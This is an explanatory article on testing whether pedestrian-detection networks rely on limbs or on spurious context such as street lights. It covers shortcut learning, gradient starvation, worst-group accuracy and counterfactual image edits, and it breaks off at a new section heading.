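# Limbs or street light: testing whether a neural network detects pedestrians by concepts that generalise

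## What is the difference between detecting limbs and detecting a street light?

A pedestrian detector is a neural network that draws boxes around the people in an image, usually from a camera on a vehicle, and gives each box a confidence score. Automated cars use such detectors to decide when to brake. A detector may find people correctly by responding to arms and legs, which people have wherever they are, or to an object that happened to stand near people in the training images, such as a street light. Both kinds of detector can score equally well on new images similar to the training images, but the kind that relies on street lights misses people on unlit roads.

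The street light example is hypothetical. In a similar example from the Lamarr Institute's *Why AI needs to be explainable*, Matthias Jakobs imagines a network that recognises pedestrians by the paving of a sidewalk and then misses the same person on a bike path of another colour. Jakobs also describes a real network that very accurately distinguished photographs with trains from those without, mainly by using the rails.

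### What a network computes, and what people call it

A neural network consists of simple units stacked in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The output is the unit's activation. The first layer takes pixel values as input, each later layer takes the activations of earlier ones, and the last layer outputs the boxes and scores. Together, a layer's activations are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, calls this space the layer's latent space.

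To train a detector, people first label images by drawing a box around every pedestrian. A learning algorithm then compares the network's output with those boxes and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Nobody tells the network what a leg is. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part I* (2020) recounts that older detectors first extracted features from the image, which engineers could choose by hand, and then classified them. With more computing power, engineers could feed in the raw image and let the lower layers form features during training. These learned features can fit the task better than hand-chosen ones, but nobody has a list of what they are.

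A concept here is a property that a person can name and label in images. Schwalbe's examples include whole scenes ("rainy"), objects ("person"), their parts ("leg") and textures ("striped"). Body parts are interesting in a pedestrian detector because they are missing from its output. The detector returns a box around a whole person, so anything in it that corresponds to "leg" would be somewhere in the middle layers. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) quotes a narrower definition that counts only features that matter to the model's decision. The wider definition is more convenient because it leaves open whether a detector uses a given concept.

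*Salient ImageNet* (2021), a study of image classifiers, distinguishes core attributes, which are always part of what the object is, from spurious attributes, which tend to occur with the object but are not part of it, such as flowers with a vase. Limbs are a core attribute of a pedestrian in this sense, but a street light is not. If street lights tend to appear with pedestrians in the training data, the correlation is spurious, meaning that it holds in those data but may not hold where people use the system.

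A decision rule that relies on such a link is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularised the term, applying it to a number of failures that researchers had previously discussed separately, under names such as "dataset bias". In one of its examples, rats in a maze relied on the smell of the paint, which made them seem able to tell apart subtle shades of colour. This surprised the experimenters because rats see colour poorly.

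Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on fresh data from the same source, but fails when conditions change. A rule that fits the training data but fails on that fresh data is ordinary overfitting, and a rule that works in all three cases is the intended solution. They demonstrated this with a small network trained to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or position. The network used position, and when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing.

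### Ten thousand crops

Invented numbers can illustrate the street light case too. Suppose a tester cuts 10,000 small rectangles, or crops, out of street images, and the task is only to say whether each crop contains a pedestrian. This is simpler than real detection, which also requires placing a box around each pedestrian. Of the 5,000 crops with a pedestrian, 4,750 show a street light nearby and 250 show no light. Of the 5,000 crops without a pedestrian, 250 show a light and 4,750 do not.

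The test is run on two idealised detectors. The street-light rule labels a crop "pedestrian" if and only if it contains a street light. The limb rule labels a crop "pedestrian" whenever it detects limbs, but its limb detection is wrong on 5% of the crops in every group.

| Crops | Number | Street-light rule | Limb rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, street light | 4,750 | 100% | 95% |
| Pedestrian, no street light | 250 | 0% | 95% |
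| No pedestrian, street light | 250 | 0% | 95% |
| No pedestrian, no street light | 4,750 | 100% | 95% |
| **Overall accuracy** | 10,000 | 95% | 95% |
| **Accuracy with the four groups weighted equally** | | 50% | 95% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | 0% | 95% |

Each rule gets 9,500 crops right. The street-light rule misses 250 pedestrians and raises 250 false alarms, and the limb rule does the same on average. So any score computed from hits, misses and false alarms will be the same for both rules.

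The difference lies in where the errors fall. Overall accuracy is a weighted average,

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄,

where each a is the accuracy on one group and each w is that group's share of the test. For the street-light rule two of the accuracies are 1 and two are 0, so A is simply the share of crops in which light and pedestrian are both present or both absent. That share is 95% here. Give each group a weight of one quarter and it is 50%, no better than a coin. The limb rule stays at 95% under any weights at all. On a road with no lights only the second and fourth groups are left, and the street-light rule misses every single pedestrian.

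The worst-group accuracy is the smallest of the four accuracies. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, formed groups the same way, by crossing each label with each value of the spurious feature, and trained networks to do well on the worst group. The measure is useful because a weighted average can never be lower than its smallest term, so a detector's accuracy on a road will not fall below its worst-group accuracy, whatever mixture of the four groups appears there.

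That guarantee holds only if the mix of images within each group stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that when the mix of bird species changed within a small group of a standard test, most existing methods lost much of their worst-group accuracy.

The standard test is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues built by pasting photographs of water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land. It is a fair real-world counterpart to the invented crops. According to *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), its four training groups hold 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057 images. The two small groups, where bird and background disagree, make up 240 of the 4,795 images, or 5%, the same proportion as in the table. Sagawa and colleagues used ordinary training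 to fit a common image network to these images. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images and 60.0% on the worst group. A network that used only the background would have scored close to zero on that group, so this one presumably used both bird and background, as real networks usually do, rather than following just one of the two rules.

The choice of weights also matters in practice. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) explains that the Waterbirds test set, unlike the training set, has equal numbers of each background within each kind of bird. The researchers report an average that weights the group scores by their training proportions, so groups that are rare in the training set barely affect the average, even though the test set contains plenty of them.

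So a high score on a test set from the same source as the training data cannot show whether a network uses the limb rule or the street-light rule. Engineers usually make such a test set by splitting one collection of images at random, which puts the same 95% correlation in both parts. Geirhos and colleagues say that telling the rules apart is impossible as long as all tests use data of this kind. This is a little too strong for the crops, where a tester with labels for street lights could break the score down by group and find the group that scores 0%. But someone would first have to suspect street lights and pay for the labels, and the data would have to contain exceptions to the correlation. The pictures of stars and moons had no exceptions, so no breakdown of the score would have exposed the rule. In that case, the tester needs images from elsewhere, or images made for the purpose, in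 which the correlation no longer holds.

### Context is sometimes evidence

A generalisable concept is one that still indicates the label across all the conditions in which people will use the system, so a change of conditions can turn a good concept into a bad one. For example, Lee and colleagues describe a self-driving car trained to recognise humans by specific clothes, which may fail in a region with another climate or culture. Clothes can fail in this way even though they seem much more closely connected to a person than a street light does. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* found that leading detectors did well when the training and test images came from the same dataset and poorly when the test images came from another. This does not prove that the detectors used shortcuts, because cameras and cities differ in many ways, but it does show that a detector's score on one dataset is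 a poor guide to its performance on another.

Some cues outside the person's outline are legitimate. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, divides cues more finely than into core and spurious. A network that tells sweaters from shoes might use the shape that defines them, typical cues that people also use (shoelaces), typical cues that people do not use (a texture common in sweaters), or accidents of the dataset, such as a background colour. A pavement, like shoelaces, is a typical cue that people also use. Towns build pavements for people to walk on, so a blurred upright shape on one is more likely to be a person than the same shape in a field.

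*Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such context affects the classification of traffic signs. The researchers rendered matching sets of images of 82 German signs. In some sets, each sign stood in likely surroundings, such as a country road for the wildlife warning and a town for the warning about children. In the others, the surroundings were random. When the test images had likely surroundings, networks trained with likely surroundings always did better than those trained with random ones. In 16 of 18 comparisons, networks trained with likely surroundings and tested with random ones did worst.

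The same background helped slightly in the first kind of test, where one network scored 99.89% against 99.88%, and hurt slightly in the second, where it scored 99.80% against 99.83%. A traffic sign is easy to read without its surroundings, but a person in a dark coat at night is harder to make out, so context might well help or hurt more in that case. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that whether attention to the background is desirable depends on what the designers want the system to do.

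*NightSteps* (2026), a benchmark for predicting whether a pedestrian is about to cross a road at night, includes a case where limbs alone led to the wrong answer. A person in Madrid stood still at the kerb, and every model got the prediction wrong. The person crossed because the traffic light turned green, which the footage did not show. Detecting a person is a different task, but it would be odd to call the traffic light a spurious feature for predicting a crossing.

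Other researchers trust context less. *COS429 Report* classed sidewalks and crosswalks as non-pedestrian cues, changed the training to make a detector rely on them less, and reported improved results. It is a student project, so the evidence is weak.

Among the invented crops in the table, a street light is 19 times as common with a pedestrian as without one (95% against 5%), and so is a positive answer from the limb rule. A detector that weighted both cues correctly for its training data would be nearly certain when they agreed. If limbs were visible but there was no street light, the cues would cancel exactly, and the detector would put the chance of a pedestrian at 50%. It would be treating the absence of a street light as evidence against a pedestrian, which is sound in the training data but dangerous on a country road.

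A contextual cue should therefore be judged by whether its link to pedestrians has a reason to persist and by what happens when the cue is missing. The pavement's link has a stronger reason to persist than the street light's, but the difference is one of degree, since towns also tend to put lights where people walk. Relying on the pavement can still fail just as badly, because the pedestrian a car most needs to detect is the one who has stepped off it. Humans seem to cope fairly well when context is missing. Geirhos and colleagues note that people react faster to objects in their expected surroundings, but that removing those surroundings harms their judgements much less than a network's.

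A detector that relies on limbs can also fail. A parked car or a long coat can hide the legs, and a person in a wheelchair has their legs in a position that may be rare in the training data of a detector trained on walkers. Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*, added artificial obstructions to test images and measured the confidence scores of detectors for whole pedestrians, upper bodies and lower bodies. When an obstruction covered the upper body, the detector trained only on lower bodies was the least affected, and vice versa. This result is unsurprising, and it suggests that a detector works better when it can use several body parts instead of one.

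Limbs can also appear where there is no pedestrian. Lee and colleagues mention pictures of people in advertisements on trucks. The limb rule looks safe in the table because the four groups differ only in pedestrians and street lights. If there were a fifth group, of people behind parked cars, the rule's worst-group accuracy could drop to zero too.

### Whether a network has the concept of a limb

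All this assumes that "limb" sensibly describes something a network responds to, and Freiesleben doubts that researchers are entitled to that assumption. Training favours any feature that helps the network estimate how probable each label is given the image, whether or not people have a word for that feature. A network could therefore recognise the same things as people without developing the concepts people rely on to recognise them, although the usual reasoning is that it must have developed those concepts too.

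Freiesleben concludes from two observations that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. First, engineers routinely adapt a network trained for one task to another with little new data, which would not work if the network had learned only accidents of the first dataset. Second, a faint pattern of noise, invisible to people, can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, so the classifier must be responding to something that people do not use. Freiesleben speculates that the useful non-human concepts outnumber the human ones.

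*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) gives another reason why the match should be imperfect. People share concepts partly because they have to talk to one another and because they face many different tasks, and training a classifier imposes neither demand. A network therefore need not learn the concept "leg", but some networks may still do so, since legs are a conspicuous and fairly reliable sign of a person.

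This doubt raises a third possibility in the pedestrian example. The detector might respond to the texture of trouser fabric, or to pairs of upright edges a certain distance apart. It would then behave like the limb rule on most images, including those of unlit roads, and would pass any test that only removed the street lights. But it might miss a person with bare legs, or label two bollards as a pedestrian with high confidence.

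## Why would training produce a street-light detector, and do real models take such shortcuts?

Training reduces an error called the loss, usually by gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If street lights help to predict the label, gradient descent strengthens the weights that respond to them, just as it does for legs.

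This explains why a detector might use street lights as well as limbs. It might use street lights instead of limbs because of how fast it learns each of them.

### How one feature starves another

Suppose a very simple detector gives each of the invented crops the score

f = a·s + b·l.

Here s is +1 if the crop contains a street light and −1 otherwise, and l is +0.1 if the crop contains limbs and −0.1 otherwise. The limb signal is ten times smaller because a simple filter responds only weakly to legs, which vary in pose, size and clothing. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that limbs match the label on every crop, while the street light still matches it on 95%. The weights a and b start at zero.

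Let y be +1 for a crop with a pedestrian and −1 for a crop without one, and let m = y·f, which is positive when the score has the right sign. The standard loss for classification, cross-entropy, is log(1 + e^(−m)) for each crop. Differentiating it shows how strongly each crop pushes on each weight:

push on a = y·s·p and push on b = y·l·p, where p = 1/(1 + e^m).

The factor p is the probability that the detector currently assigns to the wrong answer. If the detector already classifies a crop correctly and confidently, p is near zero, so training on that crop hardly changes the detector.

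At the start, p is ½ for every crop. The average push on a is (0.95 − 0.05) × ½ = 0.45, and the average push on b is 0.1 × ½ = 0.05. Changing b also affects the score only a tenth as much as changing a, so the limbs' contribution grows 90 times more slowly than the light's. By the time the light contributes 2 to the score, the limbs contribute about 0.03.

As a grows, p shrinks on the crops where light and label agree. Eventually a almost stops growing, near ln 19 ≈ 2.9, where p is 0.05 on those crops and 0.95 on the exceptions. The average push on b is then 0.1 × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.0095, about a fifth of what it was. Half of that comes from the exceptions, which are one crop in twenty. Without them, a would keep growing and the push on b would fade towards zero.

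*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in a simplified setting where one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some of them. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a general definition. Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger in the data lowers the fully trained model's response to j, or in symbols

dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0,

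where s_i is the strength of feature i and z_j* is the trained model's response to feature j. The paper proves that a stronger feature starves a weaker one when the two overlap in the training examples. The proof covers two features, two classes and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights.

The same researchers trained a small network to separate two sets of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the sets just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, other optimisers and several standard remedies for overfitting did not change this, but penalising large output scores restored the curved boundary, as one would expect if overconfidence was cutting off the gradient.

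Starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature is as reliable in use as in training, ignoring the weaker features protects the network from overfitting to them.

### A bias towards simple features

In the small calculation, the detector eventually comes to rely on the limbs. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) recounts proofs that a linear network, trained for long enough on classes that a straight boundary can separate, approaches the boundary with the widest margin. For the crops, that boundary uses only limbs. But the network approaches it slowly, and engineers stop training long before it gets there.

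Shah and colleagues found that non-linear networks may never learn complex features when a simpler one is available. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. In one of their datasets, a feature that needed only one piece predicted 95% of the labels, as the invented street light does. The other features each needed six pieces and predicted every label. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and made no errors on test data. Networks trained with it scored about 95%, and scrambling that feature reduced their accuracy to chance.

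These networks got between 98.4% and 99.9% of their training examples right, which is more than the simple feature alone allows, so they had presumably memorised most of the exceptions. In the street-light case, the exceptions supply half of the remaining training pressure to detect limbs. A network large enough to memorise 500 such crops can remove that half without learning anything about limbs.

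Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with images. They placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, always pairing zero with a car and one with a truck. Four standard image networks learned only the digit, and swapping the vehicles at random had no effect on their answers. One of the four reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to learn from, so it was capable of telling them apart.

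The theory behind these experiments is narrower than the experiments. Shah and colleagues prove the effect for a network with one hidden layer, on a dataset built for the purpose. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) treat the effect more rigorously, also for one hidden layer. They point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because nobody had a general definition of a "feature".

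The claim that a street light is simpler than a pair of legs in this sense is therefore a guess, but a reasonable one, because street lights are rigid and look much alike, while legs bend and cross. The effect is also not always so extreme. The network trained on Waterbirds apparently used the bird as well as the background.

### How the correlation gets into the data

A network can learn this shortcut only if street lights and pedestrians occur together in the training images. Driving datasets are recorded by cars with cameras, so they contain whatever is along the cars' routes. *Pedestrian Detection* (2022) suggests that such datasets contain relatively few pedestrians and too little variety of surroundings. Someone who wants more pedestrians per hour of recording will drive through town centres, which have street lights. Consecutive video frames also show the same people beside the same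 lamp posts, so even a dataset with many images can have few independent scenes.

Sielemann and colleagues got a similar correlation when they chose backgrounds for their traffic signs. They picked 70 urban and 70 natural panoramas from an online library and tried to match the times of day between the two sets, but 13 of the urban scenes had artificial light, compared with one of the natural scenes.

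Labelling may add to the problem. Annotators draw boxes around the people they can see, and at night those are mostly people under lights. If an annotator overlooks someone in the dark, that person counts as background, and the loss penalises the detector for finding them. Checking whether this happens, and how often, would take a second round of labelling with brightened images or another sensor.

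The detection task also makes a pure street-light rule unlikely. Half of the invented crops contained a pedestrian, but a real detector has to consider thousands of places in each image, and nearly all of them contain no pedestrian, including most of those near a street light. A detector that drew a box beside every street light would have a very high loss. More likely, a detector would learn to score a possible person higher when a street light is nearby. It would look normal on lit streets and miss more people on dark roads.

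### Shortcuts in image classifiers

The best-known case is a classifier that recognised horses partly by a watermark, which happened to appear in photographs of horses in the Pascal VOC 2007 dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered this, and *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) confirmed it with another method, which also highlighted the rider. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in 1904 but was reacting to unconscious signals from its trainer.

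Another standard example is a model that learns to recognise cows in pastures and then fails on cows on beaches. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) credits this example to Beery and colleagues. *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (Borji, 2021) studied household objects photographed in unusual positions and places. Cropping the images to the object improved the accuracy of six networks by around 20% to 30%. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%. Cropping also removes other objects that a classifier might name instead, so part of this gain is unrelated to shortcuts.

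### When the background starts to matter

These cases show that networks take shortcuts, but not how strong a correlation has to be before a network uses it. The traffic-sign study by Sielemann and colleagues comes closer to answering that because the researchers controlled the correlation. They made six datasets, one for each combination of likely or random surroundings and three degrees of variation in camera angle. Each dataset had 41,000 training images and 49,200 test images. They trained three networks on each: two sizes of ConvNeXt, a fairly recent design, and the older ResNet50.

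To measure attention to the background, they made heatmaps that score how much each part of an image contributed to the answer. They then added up the positive scores that fell on the sign and divided by the total for the image. A lower share on the sign means that the background counted for more. They used two methods of making heatmaps, Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM. These are the shares for networks trained on signs seen from the front:

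| Network | Kernel SHAP, random surroundings | Kernel SHAP, likely surroundings | Grad-CAM, random surroundings | Grad-CAM, likely surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 65.9% | 63.3% | 54.7% | 58.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 63.7% | 61.9% | 81.5% | 68.7% |
| ResNet50 | 74.2% | 73.1% | 91.9% | 90.4% |

Training with likely surroundings usually moved attention towards the background. Kernel SHAP showed this shift in eight of nine comparisons across all camera angles, by 0.5 to 2.6 percentage points, and Grad-CAM showed it in seven of nine, by 0.4 to 12.8 points. The table includes one of the exceptions, ConvNeXt-Small, for which Grad-CAM showed a shift away from the background and Kernel SHAP showed a shift towards it.

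Variation in camera angle had no clear effect on attention, but the choice of task did. Under Kernel SHAP, networks that only had to tell apart signs of one shape put 2.7 to 8.0 points more of their attention on the sign, a larger shift than any the surroundings caused. Sielemann and colleagues presume that a network dealing with several shapes uses the background to find the sign's outline, which is a good reason to use it.

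The loss of accuracy on test images with random surroundings was tiny for signs that faced the camera. When the angle varied most, the loss rose to only 0.08 points for ConvNeXt-Small and did not rise for ResNet50.

A street light could matter more to a pedestrian detector than the surroundings do to a sign classifier. Signs are so easy to read that the intended feature is probably the strong one, and learning it leaves little gradient for learning the others. The surroundings also carry little information, because knowing that a sign stands in a town still leaves dozens of the 82 signs possible. A pedestrian detector chooses between only two answers at each place, so a single correlated object can change its answer.

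### Object detectors out of context

*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested five detectors on COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. The researchers took photographs with a single labelled object and replaced the background with other natural scenes. Missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector. False alarms fell, partly because the researchers chose new backgrounds with no detectable objects.

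Pasting an object into a new scene can leave visible traces, so Zlotnikov and colleagues also examined 36,335 objects in unedited photographs. They ranked the objects by how strongly their kind is associated with the kind of scene they appeared in. In the fifth with the weakest associations, the detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects than in the middle fifth.

They also missed 8% to 23% more in the fifth with the most usual pairings, which is odd if detectors simply benefit from familiar surroundings. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow expectations about lighting, scale and position in familiar scenes, and fail when an object only partly meets them. Alternatively, typical scenes may be more crowded or show objects at a smaller size.

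In the least fitting of the new scenes, the share of objects for which the detectors drew any well-placed box, however low its score, fell by 22.5%. The scores of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%. A detector might therefore draw no box around a person in unfamiliar surroundings, and lowering the confidence threshold for braking would recover only some of the people it missed.

Other recent work on driving gives less direct evidence of such shortcuts. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) introduced synthetic images of four types of vehicle, each linked to a kind of surroundings, and most standard training methods failed almost completely on them. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) discusses models that plan a car's route directly from its sensors. These models can get competitive scores using only the car's own motion and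 its navigation instructions, so a good score is poor evidence that a model understands the road ahead. *CausalVAD* (2026) describes how a planner could learn to slow down at every intersection because other cars often brake there, but only as an illustration. In robotics more widely, *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) notes that shortcuts have received little attention and proposes masking out irrelevant parts of the image.

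### Whether larger or pretrained models avoid shortcuts

Engineers now often start from a model already trained on a huge collection of images, which might be expected to show people in every kind of place. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) found that this pretraining helps a model extrapolate to conditions missing from its later training data, such as snow for a detector trained on summer streets, but does not correct a bias in those later data. If the driving images link pedestrians to street lights, the shortcut lowers the loss for a pretrained network too. The paper also describes an indirect benefit, since a pretrained model may need only a small dataset for this later training, and a small dataset is easier to balance.

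Pretraining can also introduce shortcuts. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) found that shortcuts are widespread in models trained without labels, and warned that any system built on these models may inherit them.

Size does not solve the problem either. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 open models that match images with text. One of its tests, UrbanCars, is close to the street-light case. The model has to tell city cars from country cars, while both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, may point to the wrong answer. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.68 on ordinary images but 0.05 on the worst-scoring group of UrbanCars images. Two models that scored 83.1% and 83.0% on ordinary images scored 86.4% and 31.2% on that group.

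Larger models did better mainly on images where the background and the nearby object matched the car, so they had probably become better at using context. The amount of training data predicted performance on the worst group better than model size did, with a correlation of 0.41.

Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful selection of training data with a gain of up to 25 points, but they base this on comparing one selected and one unselected collection of about two billion images. Their other figures make the claim less convincing. Another selected collection of similar size averaged 62.8%, about the same as an unselected one at 62.2%, and a third averaged only 49.7%. The models trained on these collections also differed in design.

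The largest of the 194 models has 3.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models that answer questions about images, using 124 misleading patterns from real photographs, and found that even the best models of the time often relied on them. Further training on synthetic examples reduced the errors, including on patterns new to the models, but lowered their overall performance.

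### Evidence on pedestrian detectors themselves

Pedestrian detectors lose accuracy on new datasets and mistake certain objects for people. None of the studies here found one relying on a street light, or any other particular object that tends to stand near pedestrians. The expectation that a detector could do so comes from theory and other tasks. The ContextShift averages are the closest evidence, but they cover 30 kinds of object, and "person" is only one of them.

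*Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* also found that a general-purpose object detector generalised much better to new datasets than detectors designed for pedestrians, and that pretraining on varied images from the web helped. This could mean that the specialised detectors had learned shortcuts, or equally that their designers had tuned them to the cameras and typical box sizes of the standard tests.

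*How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) sorted 402 false alarms by hand and found that background errors were the most common kind, mainly on vertical structures, tree leaves and traffic lights. *Development of Real-time ADAS Object Detector for Deployment on CPU* (2018) also mentions poles and tree trunks that detectors label as pedestrians with high confidence. These objects probably cause errors because they look like an upright body. A detector that draws a box around a lamp post may therefore be confusing the post with a person, which is a different fault from using the post as a sign that a person is near.

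Crash statistics show a pattern that looks much like the street-light rule. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, compared cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. Its *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but no fewer at night on roads without street lights. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP), which also does injury research, crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 32% in daylight and 33% under artificial light.

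The simplest explanation is that cameras work poorly in the dark. The figures also describe whole braking systems, of which the detector is only one part. On real roads, a street light both appears in the image and illuminates the pedestrian, so crash counts cannot separate the two effects. To separate them, a tester would have to keep the pedestrian equally bright and change only whether a street light is in view.

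## What happens when the limbs or the street light are removed from the image?

A tester can edit a photograph to remove a street light while leaving the pedestrian as bright as before. Changing one element of an image and keeping the rest the same is called a counterfactual edit. If the detector's confidence falls after the edit, the street light probably contributed to that confidence. The test needs only images and the detector's outputs, so it works even if the detector's maker keeps the network secret.

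In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) removed one object at a time from ordinary photographs, filled the gap with generated background and compared a model's output before and after. One model labelled every pixel by what it showed. Removing a car noticeably changed the model's labelling of the road in 21% of cases and of the sidewalk in 22%, so it apparently used cars to tell the two apart.

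### The procedure

The tester first needs a suspect, such as an object that occurs unusually often with pedestrians in the training data. Zlotnikov and colleagues measured how well objects fit their backgrounds with a quantity that would also serve here, normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log[p(x, y) / (p(x)·p(y))] / (−log p(x, y)).

Here p(x, y) is the share of images that contain both things, and p(x) and p(y) are the shares that contain each. The result is 0 if the two occur together as often as they would by chance, and 1 if each occurs only with the other. For pedestrians and street lights in the 10,000 invented crops, it is about 0.86.

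Next, the tester makes pairs of images that differ only in the suspected feature. Erasing the street light beside a pedestrian can show whether the network then misses the pedestrian, and adding a light above an empty pavement can show whether it detects a pedestrian who isn't there. A simulator can render both versions from scratch.

The tester then runs the detector on both images. Its output is a list of boxes, which the tester reduces to one number, f(x), for each labelled pedestrian. A simple choice is the confidence of the box that best fits the pedestrian, or 0 if no box fits well enough. Including the zeros is important because they account for missed pedestrians. In the experiments by Zlotnikov and colleagues, the detectors lost many boxes on unfamiliar backgrounds, but the scores of the remaining boxes barely fell, so an average over only those boxes would have hidden most of the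 decline in performance.

For n pairs of an original image x and an edited image x′, the average effect is

E = (1/n) · Σ [f(x) − f(x′)].

An average effect of 0.04 could mean that the network's confidence fell by a negligible 0.04 for every pedestrian, or that it stopped detecting about one in twenty, which is a serious failure. The tester should therefore also count how many pedestrians' confidence scores fall below the threshold for braking.

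Positive and negative effects can also cancel out. *BSED* (2023), which introduced a method for explaining object detectors, includes a photograph in which a common detector missed a person because of the background. When the researchers masked a few pixels, the detector found the person.

### Placebo edits

Erasing anything may leave traces, and the detector may respond to those. To allow for this, the tester makes a placebo edit, which erases an equally large object that should be irrelevant, such as a drainpipe. Suppose the test gives these invented results:

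| Version of the images | Mean confidence | Fall from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | |
| Street light erased | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Irrelevant object erased | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Legs covered | 0.35 | 0.49 |

The light's net effect is 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.01, so three quarters of its apparent effect came from the editing. The remaining 0.01 might be due to chance. If the difference between the two edits varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.1, its mean over 400 images has a standard error of 0.1/√400 = 0.005, so the net effect is only two standard errors from zero.

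The legs clearly matter to this detector, but the drainpipe is a poor control for them. A patch of the same size and material pasted beside the person would be a better control.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed how much editing an image can affect a classifier's predictions. They blacked out small squares of photographs and recorded the predictions of the image classifier ResNet-50. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers started with the least relevant squares. In one example, it labelled a partly blacked-out flatworm as a crossword puzzle, which the pattern of black squares resembled. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of its predictions were unrelated to the original subject.

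Henriksson and colleagues ran something close to a control test for pedestrians. They pasted a cardboard box over people's upper halves, which a detector trained only on lower halves should not need. That detector's mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, still fell from 0.845 to 0.787. The score of the detector for whole pedestrians did not fall much more, from 0.874 to 0.791. The box is an imperfect control because a torso is good evidence that there are legs beneath it.

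The control edit should remove something about the same size as the feature being tested. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) made 3,062 edited images from 210 street scenes, each with one object removed, and measured how far each removal moved the route planned by a driving model. Larger objects tended to have larger effects. The most influential object in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, and the second most influential covered 13,932. This could be because large objects are usually close and block the way, or because removing them replaces more of the image. Comparing the effect of removing a bus with that of removing a litter bin would not separate the two explanations.

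The same kind of test works on text. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested models that write down a reason before planning a route. They changed the meaning of the written reason, measured how far the route moved, and subtracted the movement caused by a rewording that kept the meaning. In one of the four models, a reason for the opposite manoeuvre moved the route no more than the rewording did.

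Choosing a placebo takes judgement, because nobody knows in advance that a drainpipe is irrelevant. The detector might use it as evidence of a nearby house, and so perhaps of a pavement. Using several kinds of placebo gives a range of effects. If removing the street light has an effect well outside that range, there is stronger evidence that the detector relies on it.

At night, the street light also illuminates the scene. *Precise Object and Effect Removal with Adaptive Target-Aware Attention* (2025) found that earlier editing tools often erased an object but left its shadow or reflection. It introduced ObjectClear, which removes these too, as testers usually want. Manalu and colleagues used ObjectClear but still had to discard scenes with visible traces, such as the red glare of an erased car's taillights.

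But removing a street light's glow would darken the pedestrian, and the test would again mix the two effects it is meant to separate. The tester should erase the lamp and its post but keep the light on the pedestrian. This leaves a pool of light with no source, which the detector might use in place of the post. Daytime photographs avoid this problem, but they can only show whether the detector responds to an unlit lamp.

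### Dividing the credit between two features

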